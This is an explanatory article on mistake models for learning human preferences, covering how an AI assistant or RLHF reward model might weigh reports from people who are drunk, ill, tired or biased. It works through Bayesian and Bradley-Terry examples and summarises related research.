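# A theory of mistakes for human feedback: how much to trust what people say they want when they are drunk, ill, tired or biased

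## Why a system that learns from people needs a model of their mistakes

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, a mistake model is a description of how people's words and choices depart from what they value. Suppose a person tells an AI assistant at noon that they want to stop drinking, then at midnight, after most of a bottle of wine, tells it to order another. These two preference reports (statements or choices that indicate a person prefers one outcome to another) conflict. If the assistant follows the latest instruction, it orders the wine. If it counts the two reports equally, it has no answer. To side with the noon report, it needs a reason to treat the midnight one as worse evidence of what the person values. Neither report contains that reason, so the assistant needs a mistake model to supply it.

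A friend would point out at once that the person is drunk, but that is only a rough guide to whether to believe them. If the same drunk person complains of chest pain, the assistant should believe them and call for help. The noon statement could also be unreliable, perhaps because the person had just left a doctor's appointment and was repeating what the doctor wanted to hear. A usable model of mistakes therefore has to cover which conditions damage which judgements, by how much, and in what direction.

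### From reports to values

Value learning is the proposal that designers should leave an AI system uncertain about what people want and have it find out, instead of giving it a fixed goal. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, gives a working definition of a value learner as a system that tries to predict human preferences and, while still learning, acts on its current understanding of them. It keeps several hypotheses about what a person wants and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Most of that evidence is people's reports of their preferences, such as the drinker's two messages.

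Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer what people want. It searches for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that would explain their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. A program that watches a commuter take the longer road along the river every morning might infer that the commuter values the view, or hates traffic lights. But people do not behave consistently enough for this kind of inference to be safe. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an article based on an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, gives the example of people who ask for healthy food when relaxed and greasy food when stressed. Each request would suggest a different reward function.

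Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version that has reached the public, because developers train chatbots with it. *Constitutional AI* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how crowdworkers usually rate thousands of a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. In the common form, a rater chooses which of two answers is better, and developers fit a reward function to many such choices and train the model to score well on it. A rater seven hours into a shift who is comparing two long answers about tax law may well pick the one that sounds more confident.

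Methods that learn from human feedback need an assumption that connects what people say they want to what they value. Someone who orders wine at midnight might love wine and choose well, or might be far better off without it and reliably choose badly at night. The order isn't evidence for either explanation unless the designer assumes something about how well people choose.

### The usual formula and its single β

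The standard assumption is a short formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B)))

A and B are two outcomes, such as "another bottle" and "no more tonight". The left-hand side is the probability that the person picks A when offered both. U(A) and U(B) are the values of the two outcomes to the person. Nobody can observe these values directly, so the learner tries to estimate them. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. β is the reliability parameter, which sets how strongly the person's choices track their values.

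Suppose A is better than B by 2 units. The person chooses at random when β is 0, and picks A about 62 percent of the time when β is 0.25, about 88 percent when it is 1, and more than 99.99 percent when it is 5. The formula also makes errors more common when the two options are close in value, which seems right, because people do get near-ties wrong more often than obvious choices. Statisticians call a version of this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually call it Boltzmann rationality.

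The formula usually has one β for everybody at all times, so it treats a rested, sober rater and an exhausted or drunk one as equally reliable. RLHF developers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless if everyone is equally reliable, because doubling every U and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale of the reward function can make up for any fixed value of β. But no single scale can make up for reliability that varies from one report to the next.

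Suppose the assistant has collected thirty reports from the drinker over a month, ten at noon against drinking and twenty at midnight in favour. A model with a single β treats these as thirty answers to one question, two thirds of which favour the wine. The best fit sets σ(β(U(wine) − U(no wine))) equal to 2/3, which makes β(U(wine) − U(no wine)) equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. This is positive, so the learner concludes that the person values drinking more than stopping. Three hundred more reports in the same proportion would only make it more confident. The learner misses the difference between the noon and midnight answers because the formula has no term for the time of day or for anything else about the speaker's condition.

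Dearnaley's account of value learners relies on good evidence tending to correct a poor starting guess, which is true when one of the hypotheses under consideration is correct. He points out that the right hypothesis may not yet be among them, and in that case more evidence leads the learner to the least bad of the wrong ones. He also wants a value learner to track where its model of human preferences is valid and to grow more cautious near the limits of that range. This is good advice, but it presupposes much of what a model of mistakes would provide. A model fitted to someone's preferences when they are sober is outside its valid range when they are drunk, and the learner can't detect this unless it already treats drunkenness as relevant.

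### Why better prediction does not solve it

A system would still need a model of the person's mistakes even if it replaced the crude formula with the best possible predictor of what the person will do. Such a predictor would handle the midnight order very well, forecasting that the person will ask for more by the third glass, but it would give the system no grounds for refusing.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner only has to produce a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem, and he considers it wide open.

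Machine learning ordinarily treats a more accurate model as a better one, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system do what that person would have done. People want AI systems partly for decisions that are better than any available human expert's, and to make a better decision the system has to depart from human behaviour somewhere. A mistake model picks out where to depart and, by implication, which behaviour to keep. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." In the lookup table, the person swears off wine in the row for noon and orders it in the row for midnight, and neither row is marked as the error.

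Christiano also thinks standard training cannot identify which decisions are mistakes, because it rewards accuracy, and a model can predict good and bad decisions equally accurately without separating them. The error models in use when he wrote were very simple. Some added random noise to observations of the expert's behaviour. Others treated people's choices as random but tilted towards the better action, as in the formula above. Christiano objects that evolution produced a tangle of interacting processes, not a rational agent with noise added. A principled search for whatever the brain is optimising would most likely return something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone is looking for. He doubts that describing how people depart from their goals would be any easier than building a complete model of human behaviour. He even allows that cognitive science might eventually show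 the question to be ill-defined.

He makes an exception for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are close enough to rational that a simple error model works. He doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. The drinker's case falls somewhere in between, because the decision is small but people are notoriously bad at following their own plans about drinking.

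The core argument seems hard to fault, because a training target that rewards agreement with behaviour cannot also reward disagreement with it. The contents of the lookup table are more debatable. It covers everything the person would do, including how they would answer if asked the next morning whether the second bottle was a mistake. Human writing contains many such judgements, in apologies, memoirs and medical textbooks, so a language model trained on it can predict fairly well what people count as a mistake. This helps a lot where people agree about which state to trust, as they mostly do about drunken purchases. It helps less elsewhere, because the next morning's answer is also a preference report, and a hangover may distort someone's judgement of whether the party was worth it.

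A reader's comment under Christiano's essay suggests that the system could default to maximising the person's agency when a preference is unclear. This does little to settle the drinker's case, because the system must still choose between respecting the drinker's agency at midnight by placing the order and protecting the plan they made at noon by declining it.

### Dearnaley's "mistake theory"

If a learner cannot get the mistake model from prediction alone, it must be given the model or pointed to it. Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, treats the model as part of the background knowledge that an AI system should start with. A basin of attraction is a region of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. He claims that an AI system whose goals start close enough to human values will come to match them fully, because it will see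 that its goals are probably flawed and will research how to correct them. He presents the argument as numbered steps in the AI's first-person reasoning and notes under each step what the AI has to know to follow it.

He considers a system fully aligned when it makes the decisions that people would agree with if they were fully informed, had hindsight and were thinking clearly. A system that learns from people cannot aim for this without some idea of what unclear thinking looks like.

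In the second-to-last step, Dearnaley writes that human capabilities vary between individuals and within one individual over time. He says that being sick, tired, asleep, injured, hungry, thirsty, upset or drunk can lower them temporarily, and that sickness, injury and old age can lower them permanently. He also lists cognitive biases, which are specific types of error that most people make in specific circumstances. He suggests that these may arise because people rely too much on mental shortcuts that save effort and were perhaps useful on average in the environment where humans evolved, or because humans became capable of abstract thought only recently. He also estimates that working memory holds only about five concepts, and notes that people supplement it with notepads and smartphones.

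In a note at the end of the step, Dearnaley says that value learning "might well discover a mistake theory" unaided, because human writing contains plenty of descriptions of human error. But he thinks ignorance of such a theory is one of the likelier causes of confusion that "could actually derail the STEM research project" of finding out what humans value. Supplying the basics from the start removes one plausible reason for value learning to fail to converge.

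Those two remarks conflict slightly, since the precaution looks redundant if the knowledge is in every library. The worry still applies, in a different form, to systems built on language models. A model trained on most of the internet has certainly been trained on text saying that tired people make poor decisions. But the reward function that developers fit to its raters' picks, with a single β, still treats a tired rater's pick like any other. The model's knowledge about fatigue doesn't help unless the procedure that learns from feedback uses it.

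In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Dearnaley says he thinks the theory should come from evolutionary psychology. He proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, and he wants the definition to come with a "theory of errors" covering when and why people might be wrong. His example is people operating "out of distribution", a machine-learning phrase for conditions unlike the ones that shaped a system, as when people whose appetite for sugar and fat suited a scarce food supply shop in a supermarket. He describes a good part of evolutionary psychology as "plausible just-so-hypotheses", and claims only that it provides a clear target and a field of study to begin from.

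Dearnaley contributes a requirement, a rough inventory, and a suggestion about where to look for the explanation, but neither the 2024 argument nor the 2025 post supplies a formula or an experiment. They give no value of β for a person with a fever, don't estimate how far a given bias shifts a choice, and don't test whether a learner with a theory of mistakes does better than one without. The inventory also groups together conditions that work quite differently. For example, someone asleep makes no reports, while someone thirsty makes perfectly good ones about water.

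Dearnaley has since added a default rule for when people tell an AI system that it is doing something wrong. *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) drafts this rule as one of several principles that developers could train into a system. The system should begin by taking the correction at face value, even though the person might be "mistaken, impaired, confused" or trying to deceive it. It should act otherwise only if it can confidently disprove the correction, because a capable system that wrongly ignores a correction could do enormous damage. Another principle covers people's wishes about their own lives. The system generally defers to these wishes, but if someone's goals are confused or impaired, it may try to improve on them, by persuasion where possible. It also has some duty to step in when the person risks serious harm to themselves.

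Under these principles, the system treats a drunk person's "stop" differently from a drunk person's "order another", which seems right given the harm each could do. Stopping usually does little harm and can be reversed, so the system can obey "stop" from almost anyone in almost any state. The principles don't specify how much evidence amounts to a confident disproof, and working that out requires numbers that the earlier posts lack.

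### Noise, bias, or a change in what is good for the person

What a person says they want may change between noon and midnight because of noise, a bias, or a real change in what is good for them. The word "mistake" is too coarse to separate these causes, and a system that confuses them will do the wrong thing even if it has correctly noticed that the person is drunk.

Noise is error with no preferred direction, which the formula represents as a lower β. A tired person comparing two insurance policies might misread a line and pick the worse one, but on another evening they might just as easily make a mistake that favours the better one. Noise slows learning, but over many independent reports the errors cancel and people still choose the better option more often, provided β is above zero.

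Bias is error with a preferred direction, and no positive value of β can represent it, because under the standard formula the worse option never wins more than half the time. A simple repair is to add a term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B)) + b)

Here b is a push towards A that has nothing to do with A's value. Suppose A is ordering a second bottle, which is worse for the person by 1 unit, β is 1, and the pull of a drink at midnight gives b a value of 2. The person then orders the bottle 73 percent of the time. Observing more midnights would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but would not bring it below half. Davey describes a well-studied pattern of this sort, time inconsistency, in which people want their future selves to get up early, save money or avoid alcohol, but no longer want to when the moment comes. Because the pattern is regular, a learner that expects it can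 make some allowance for it.

A real change differs from these errors because U itself has changed and the person is not mistaken. Someone who turned down soup at noon and asks for it at six has become hungry, and the system should give them soup. Dearnaley reasonably lists hunger and thirst as impairments, since a very hungry person may judge a mortgage poorly, though they can still judge well whether they want dinner. The same condition can lower β for some questions, add a bias on others, and change the true answer to a few.

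The hard part is telling a bias from a real change. A person with no bias, for whom the second bottle really was better by 1 unit, would also order it 73 percent of the time, so behaviour alone does not show which is the case. In a milder example Evans gives Davey, someone who has promised to clean the house goes to a party instead when a friend calls with a last-minute invitation. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" he asks. He thinks that sorting actions into biases and values is difficult, perhaps impossible, in general.

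If the drinker's midnight message is noise, such as an accidental tap on the order button, the assistant can ask again. If the message is bias, the assistant should probably follow what the drinker said at noon. But a person who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop abruptly, and their midnight request for a drink may partly reflect withdrawal. Neither response is good in that case, and the assistant should help the person reach a doctor.

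## How to weigh a report by the condition of the speaker

The assistant can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how far to trust a midnight request for wine. It needs to estimate how likely the drinker would be to ask if they really valued the wine more than stopping, and how likely if they didn't. When a drunk person would probably ask either way, the request is weak evidence of what they value. Conditions that Dearnaley lists in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, such as sickness and drunkenness, matter because they change these two probabilities.

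### Where the discount comes from

Call stopping for the night A and another bottle B, and write Δ for U(A) − U(B), the amount by which stopping is better for the person. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose Δ can only be +1 (stopping is better) or −1 (the bottle is better). In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds that Δ = +1 after the report = odds before × P(report | Δ = +1) / P(report | Δ = −1)

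The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, is the weight of the report. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that stopping is better by 10, a ratio of 1/10 divides them by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a guest tells every host that dinner was delicious, the guest's reports have a ratio of 1, even if most of the dinners were delicious.

If alcohol makes someone's answers depend less on what is good for them, the two probabilities move closer together and their ratio moves towards 1, so discounting those answers needs no special principle about drunk people.

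The ratio also differs from how often the speaker is right. Someone who reliably asked for the opposite of what was good for them would be an excellent source for a listener who knew this. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports a milder version of this effect, in which simulated people with certain biases revealed more about their values than perfectly rational ones did, provided the learner modeled the bias correctly.

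### Separate values of β and b for each condition

The likelihoods come from the standard formula with a bias term:

P(A) = σ(βΔ − b)

Here b is a push towards B, the immediately tempting option. It has a minus sign because it makes the speaker less likely to say "A", whatever the truth is. Both β and b depend on the speaker's condition.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Before any report, the assistant considers Δ = +1 and Δ = −1 equally likely. A rested person has β = 2 and b = 0. A drunk person has β = 0.5 and b = 1, so alcohol makes them less reliable and biases them toward the bottle. The middle row of the table shows how a learner would model a drunk person if it allowed for the noise but ignored the bias.

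| Condition | Chance of saying "A" if stopping is better | Chance of saying "A" if the bottle is better | "A" multiplies the odds by | "B" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (β = 2, b = 0) | 88% | 12% | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| Drunk, noise only (β = 0.5, b = 0) | 62% | 38% | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Drunk, with bias (β = 0.5, b = 1) | 38% | 18% | 2.07 | 0.76 |

Suppose the person, rested at noon, says "A" (stopping is better). The odds that stopping is better rise from even to 7.4 to 1. At midnight, drunk, they say "B" (the bottle is better). If drunkenness only added noise, this second report would lower the odds to 4.5 to 1. But drunkenness also biases the person toward the bottle, so the odds fall only to 5.6 to 1. A drunk person would probably ask for the bottle in either case, 62 percent of the time if stopping is better and 82 percent if the bottle is.

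If the drunk person says "A" instead, the odds rise to about 15 to 1. Turning down the bottle is unusual for a drunk person, but about twice as common when stopping really is better. The report is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if alcohol only added noise. People reason the same way about a salesman who advises a customer not to buy.

The values of β and b also depend on the question. Being drunk strongly biases people towards wanting more alcohol, but it presumably causes few false complaints of chest pain, so a drunk person's complaint of chest pain still has a high likelihood ratio.

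Researchers who allow for unequal reliability have often given each annotator their own β, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as common. It objects that this reduces an annotator's reliability to one number that stays the same in every context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports this objection. In two datasets of human judgements, annotators' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were, and in one dataset the topic accounted for more of the variation than the annotator did. This is good evidence that β varies with the question, but weaker evidence that it varies with the speaker's condition, because the analysis didn't compare drunk and sober annotators.

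A single weight per person also cannot describe a bias. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead gives each annotator a table with the probability of each answer for each true preference. The drunk person's table would show a 62 percent chance of asking for the bottle when stopping is better, but only an 18 percent chance of turning it down when the bottle is better. Pure noise would make the two error rates equal. A table could also describe a condition instead of a person.

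### Why lower weights are not enough

A cautious designer might leave b out and simply give drunk reports less weight. This works for a few reports and fails for many.

Suppose stopping is better, and the assistant collects 100 independent drunk reports. About 62 will be "B" and 38 will be "A". Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, make the result easier to follow because each report adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Zero means even odds, and a positive number means stopping is more likely to be better.

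A learner that models drunkenness as noise adds 0.5 for each "A" and subtracts 0.5 for each "B". It ends at −12, which wrongly puts the odds at about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the bottle.

A learner that accounts for the bias adds 0.73 for each "A" and subtracts 0.27 for each "B". From the same 100 reports, it reaches a total of about +10.7, or odds of roughly 46,000 to 1 in favour of stopping. The reports included 62 requests for the bottle, and the learner's model predicts about 62 if stopping is better and about 82 if the bottle is better.

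Shrinking the weight further does not correct the first learner's error. At 0.1 per report it ends at −2.4, which is still odds of 11 to 1 for the wrong answer, and a thousand reports would take it to −24. As long as the weight is above zero and the same for both answers, the learner ends up favoring the answer that most reports give, which here is wrong because of the bias.

Giving drunk reports less weight does help when there are enough rested ones. With the invented numbers, the ten noon reports in the drinker's monthly record contribute +20. The noise-only learner subtracts 10 for the twenty midnight reports and still favours stopping by a wide margin, unlike the learner with a single β. On average, it would take about twelve drunk reports for every rested one to mislead the noise-only learner. A system that gets most of a person's reports late at night could easily reach that ratio.

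In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in language models. They took test questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and paired the correct answer to each with the answer that the bias favours. They then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, fitted reward functions to these choices and used those functions to train models. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, the trained models gave the correct answer only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the same model before this training. The size of β made practically no difference, as expected from the arithmetic. When they simulated an even split between biased and correct choices, training with β fixed at 1.0 gave 48 percent, so accuracy collapsed once the biased answers had a majority.

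The alternative sets β separately for each choice. A second language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and β falls smoothly from near 1 towards 0 as that probability rises. A person's answer to a misleading question therefore keeps its full weight unless they fall into the trap, in which case it loses most of it. Models trained this way on the same mostly biased data reached 68 percent.

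The weights in the drinking example also depend on the answer, since a drunk "A" counts for 0.73 and a drunk "B" for 0.27. The ratio of these Bayesian weights, about 2.7 to 1, leads an assistant to the right conclusion whichever option is better. If the bottle were better, 82 of 100 drunk reports would say "B" and 18 would say "A", so an assistant that weighted each "A" more than about 4.5 times as heavily as each "B" would wrongly conclude that stopping was better. An assistant that weighted each "A" less than about 1.6 times as heavily would conclude that the bottle was better even when stopping was.

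The test questions used by Horter and colleagues did not expose this danger, because the biased answer was always wrong. A detector that recognises the biased answer to a probability puzzle has more or less solved it. With the drinker, the assistant may know how alcohol biases people's choices and still not know whether this person would be better off with the bottle.

### When the assistant does not know the speaker's condition

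A typed message usually doesn't reveal whether its author is drunk. Suppose the assistant gives this a 30 percent chance. The correct procedure is to average the likelihoods over both conditions, separately for each value of Δ:

P("A" | Δ = +1) = 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.38 ≈ 0.73

P("A" | Δ = −1) = 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.14

An "A" then gives odds of about 5.3 to 1, compared with 7.4 to 1 for a speaker known to be rested and 2.1 to 1 for one known to be drunk. Averaging the two ratios would give 5.8, and plugging an average β and b into the formula would give 5.7, so both shortcuts slightly overstate the evidence.

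The answer is also evidence about whether the speaker is drunk. An "A" lowers the chance from 30 percent to about 19, and a "B" raises it to about 38, because drunk people say "B" more often than sober people do.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models attention the same way. An annotator either considers a comparison carefully or effectively tosses a coin, and nobody records which. The chance of careful attention is the same for every comparison. If the 30 percent chance of drunkenness were a 30 percent chance of a coin toss, an "A" would give odds of only 3.3 to 1. The odds are lower than with drunkenness because coin tosses produce "A" half the time and drunk people seldom do, so an "A" is less likely to have come from a drunk speaker than from an inattentive one.

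Averaging needs more care when several messages arrive on the same night. Suppose the person says "B" five times in one evening, in answer to five different questions about stopping. If the assistant applies the 30 percent average to each message separately, it gets odds of about 330 to 1 in favour of the bottle. But the person was either drunk or sober for all five answers, so the average should be taken once over the whole evening, which gives about 17 to 1. The remaining doubt comes almost entirely from the possibility that drinking explains all five answers.

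Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback face a similar problem when they don't know their raters' condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the reward function then fits an average over whatever conditions the raters were in. If those conditions mostly bias judgements in the same direction, the average shifts, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

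Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which raters make 20 percent of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference rate for that kind of answer in an evenly matched pair then rises from 50 to 53 percent. This adds only about 0.12 to the difference in fitted reward, but training can enlarge the effect. In the idealised case they analyse, the trained model's odds of producing the favoured answer are multiplied by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. They chose the percentages for illustration and offer no direct evidence that strain has shifted real RLHF ratings, and they note that the size of the effect in real systems still needs measuring.

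### Errors that many reports share

The calculation with 100 reports from drunk people assumed that the reports were independent. Reports from one person in one bad week aren't independent, and neither are reports from a hundred raters on the same night shift.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when one report's error gives no hint about another's and 1 when all the errors are identical. If v is the variance of a single report, the average of n independent reports has variance v/n. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The reports are therefore worth only

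n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 5. Collecting more of the same barely helps, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 5.

In the drinking example, this undoes most of what the learner gained by modelling the bias. The expected count was about 62 requests for the bottle if stopping was better and about 82 if the bottle was better. With 100 independent reports, the count falls within about 5 of its expected value two times in three, so the learner can tell the two cases apart. With a correlation of 0.2 between reports, that range widens to about 22 either way, and a count of 62 is unremarkable in both cases. As a rough correction, the learner can shrink its log-odds in proportion to the effective number of reports. This lowers them from +10.7 to about +0.5, or from odds of 46,000 to 1 to odds of 1.7 to 1.

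Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to a workforce of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share an employer and working conditions. A correlation of 0.1 within each group would make the 1,000 raters equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the effective number could be much higher or lower.

Correlation and bias need different remedies. Correlation between reports makes the learner too confident but doesn't favour either answer on average, and the learner can correct for it by counting fewer reports. Bias shifts the average, so the learner has to include b to correct for it. Reports from a hundred raters on a night shift may well have both problems.

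### Discounting now or asking again later

When a drunk person says what they want, the assistant can often avoid the hard judgement of how much to trust them by asking again in the morning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is how much better the assistant can expect its decision to be after hearing the answer.

Delaying a request for a bottle tonight until morning amounts to refusing it. So suppose the drinker instead asks at midnight for a weekly wine delivery, which the assistant can set up now or tomorrow. The numbers stay the same, but A now means no delivery, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 unit.

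If the drunk "B" is the only report, the odds that it is better not to set up the delivery are 0.76 to 1, a probability of 43 percent. Setting it up at once therefore has an expected loss of 0.43 units. Waiting to ask in the morning would reduce that to 0.12, because a rested answer would be wrong only 12 percent of the time. The assistant should wait if the loss from the delay is less than the difference, 0.31 units. Asking again at midnight would reduce the expected loss by about 0.06 units at best, and not at all if the person just repeats themselves.

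If the person also said "A" at noon, the odds are 5.6 to 1 against the delivery, and another rested answer is worth only 0.03 units. Another drunk answer is worth nothing, because even a second "B" would leave the odds at more than 4 to 1 against, and the assistant would do the same thing whatever it heard. It should therefore discount the midnight request and decline for now, without asking again.

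Many methods for choosing which questions to ask use a related measure, expected information gain, which is how far an answer is likely to shift the learner's beliefs. If the learner starts from even odds, a rested person's answer gives about 0.47 bits of information about Δ, roughly fourteen times the 0.035 bits or so from a drunk person's answer. Information gain counts every change of belief, including changes that would not affect what the assistant does, so the value of information is the better guide for an assistant deciding whether to bother someone.

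Several methods already choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), teachers have different values of β, which the learner knows in advance, and the learner picks the most informative teacher at each step. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) also lets teachers differ in how much they cost to query, and its algorithm decides when to ask as well as whom. These methods can treat the same person, rested and drunk, as two teachers, but if the person is drunk at midnight, the assistant has to wait to ask the rested one.

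*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) comes closer to the drinker's situation, because its method assigns questions partly by each annotator's current mood and fatigue. It assumes that people label more accurately when they are in a better mood and less tired, and it acknowledges that the earlier studies behind this assumption did not involve comparable labelling tasks. The idea is sensible, but the size of the benefit depends on how much fatigue lowers β, which has to be measured.

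Asking later fails in some ordinary cases. If the person wants soup because they are hungry now, their answer tomorrow will be about a different appetite. If they have chest pain, the harm from waiting outweighs anything the assistant could plausibly learn by asking again. The person may also be hungover in the morning, and a hangover has its own β and b. And people may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, in which case the second report includes a push that the assistant created.

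### When the assistant misjudges the condition

If the learner treats a drunk person as rested, the midnight "B" multiplies the odds by 0.14 instead of 0.76 and exactly cancels the noon "A". Over the 100 drunk reports, the learner would reach log-odds of −48, four times as far in the wrong direction as the learner that at least allowed for noise.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove several results that explain why overestimating β does so much harm. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, so a low guess does not make the learner reject it. A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident, but if the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example,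 when stopping is better and the person says "B", a learner without a bias term gives that answer a probability of 38 percent at β = 0.5, 12 percent at β = 2 and less than 1 percent at β = 5, where one mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when β is uncertain.

That advice is sound for interpreting an answer but less reliable for deciding what to ask. In one of their simulations, people were much more reliable when comparing two options than when demonstrating the behaviour they wanted. A learner that assumed β = 1 for everything underrated the comparisons and chose its questions badly. The assistant can make the same mistake when deciding whether to wait until morning to ask about the weekly delivery. If it assumed β = 0.5 for the rested drinker too, it would value that question at 0.05 units instead of the true 0.31, and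 even a small loss from delay would lead it to act on the drunk answer.

The assistant can go wrong by setting b too low or too high. Leaving out a real bias produced the learner that ended at −12. Suppose instead that the assistant assumes b = 1 for someone whose drinking makes them less reliable but doesn't bias them towards wine, and who would be better off with the bottle. This person has β = 0.5, b = 0 and Δ = −1, and says "B" in about 62 of 100 reports. The assistant's model predicts that count for a biased person who would be better off stopping, so the assistant ends at +10.7 and overrides a genuine preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people explicitly chose, and defend their method by saying that it targets biases with long experimental support. That support makes it likely that a bias is common, but doesn't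 establish that a particular person had it on a particular night.

They also tested how well their method tolerates a poor detector by adding random errors to the detector's scores. When its accuracy fell from 83 percent to 57 percent, the ratio of benefit to damage from the weights fell from 1.84 to 1.12, so the weights still did more good than harm by their measure. This test recalculated the weights without retraining a model on them. In the main experiment, the gains depended heavily on the detector. For 21 types of bias, the detector was right more than 85 percent of the time, and accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four types on which the detector did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point.

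Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones because they tend to average out over many conversations. An assistant that mistakes slurred speech after a stroke for drunkenness will make the same mistake about the same person every day, and more conversations will not correct it.

In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, the AI researcher Anca Dragan describes a theoretical result that makes this worse. Even a very small error in the model of the human, if it occurs in the wrong place, can badly distort the reward function that a system learns. She also says that a better human model guarantees a better reward function if people's behaviour is log-concave in the reward. This means roughly that the logarithm of the probability of a choice, plotted against its value, never bends upwards. She thinks this is probably not quite true of real people. The formula σ(βΔ − b) is log-concave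 for a speaker in a known condition, but the 30 percent average over drunk and rested speakers is not. The guarantee can therefore fail when the assistant accounts for its uncertainty about the speaker's condition.

An assistant that is unsure whether a drunk speaker is biased can average over both possibilities, as it does for drunkenness itself. If it starts with even odds and then sees 62 requests for the bottle in 100 reports, the odds stay even, because a biased person who is better off stopping and an unbiased one who is better off drinking would both produce that count. More drunk reports at the same rate would not change those odds. To tell the two cases apart, the assistant needs other evidence, such as the same person's answers when rested or measurements of how alcohol affects people's choices.

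## What illness, alcohol and fatigue do to judgement, and why

Experimenters can make healthy volunteers ill, drunk or tired for a few hours and compare their choices with those they or similar people make otherwise. These comparisons help an assistant set β (reliability) and b (bias) for each condition. They also show that a condition sometimes changes U itself instead of causing a mistake.

If a condition evolved to serve a purpose, the wishes that come with it probably serve that purpose too, so an assistant has some reason to go along with them. That reason doesn't apply when the condition is a breakdown. Illness looks mostly like an evolved response, drunkenness looks mostly like a breakdown, and fatigue seems to be some of each.

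### What people want when they are ill

Endotoxin is a fragment of the outer wall of bacteria such as *E. coli*. The immune system reacts to it as it would to an infection, but endotoxin can't multiply, so researchers can inject a tiny dose and make a volunteer ill for an afternoon. *The motivational drives of sickness* (Skarp, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 21 healthy young people in Stockholm who received endotoxin on one day and salt water on another, without knowing which was which. Before each injection, and again 3 and 7.5 hours later, they rated how much they wanted to do various things at that moment.

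Three hours after the endotoxin, 18 of the 24 ratings analysed had shifted. The volunteers wanted rest, their own bed and time alone more than before, and wanted exercise, walks and their friends' company less. They would also pay more to go to bed at once, on a scale from 0 to 500 Swedish kronor. Although they generally wanted to avoid people, they wanted more care from a partner, a parent or a hospital.

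Endotoxin multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "your own bed" by about 19, compared with the change on the salt-water day. It divided the odds of a higher rating for exercise by about 65, although with 21 people the true figure could plausibly be between 6 and 700. On the logarithmic scale that b uses, these are shifts of 2.9 and −4.2. A designer can't use these numbers directly in the formula, because rating one want differs from choosing between two outcomes, but they suggest that illness can easily outweigh a moderate preference.

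Skarp and colleagues ran 24 separate analyses without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the smaller shifts may be due to chance. Nobody has yet validated their questionnaire. The volunteers also had no duties that day, and a parent who had to look after a toddler while feverish might report different wishes.

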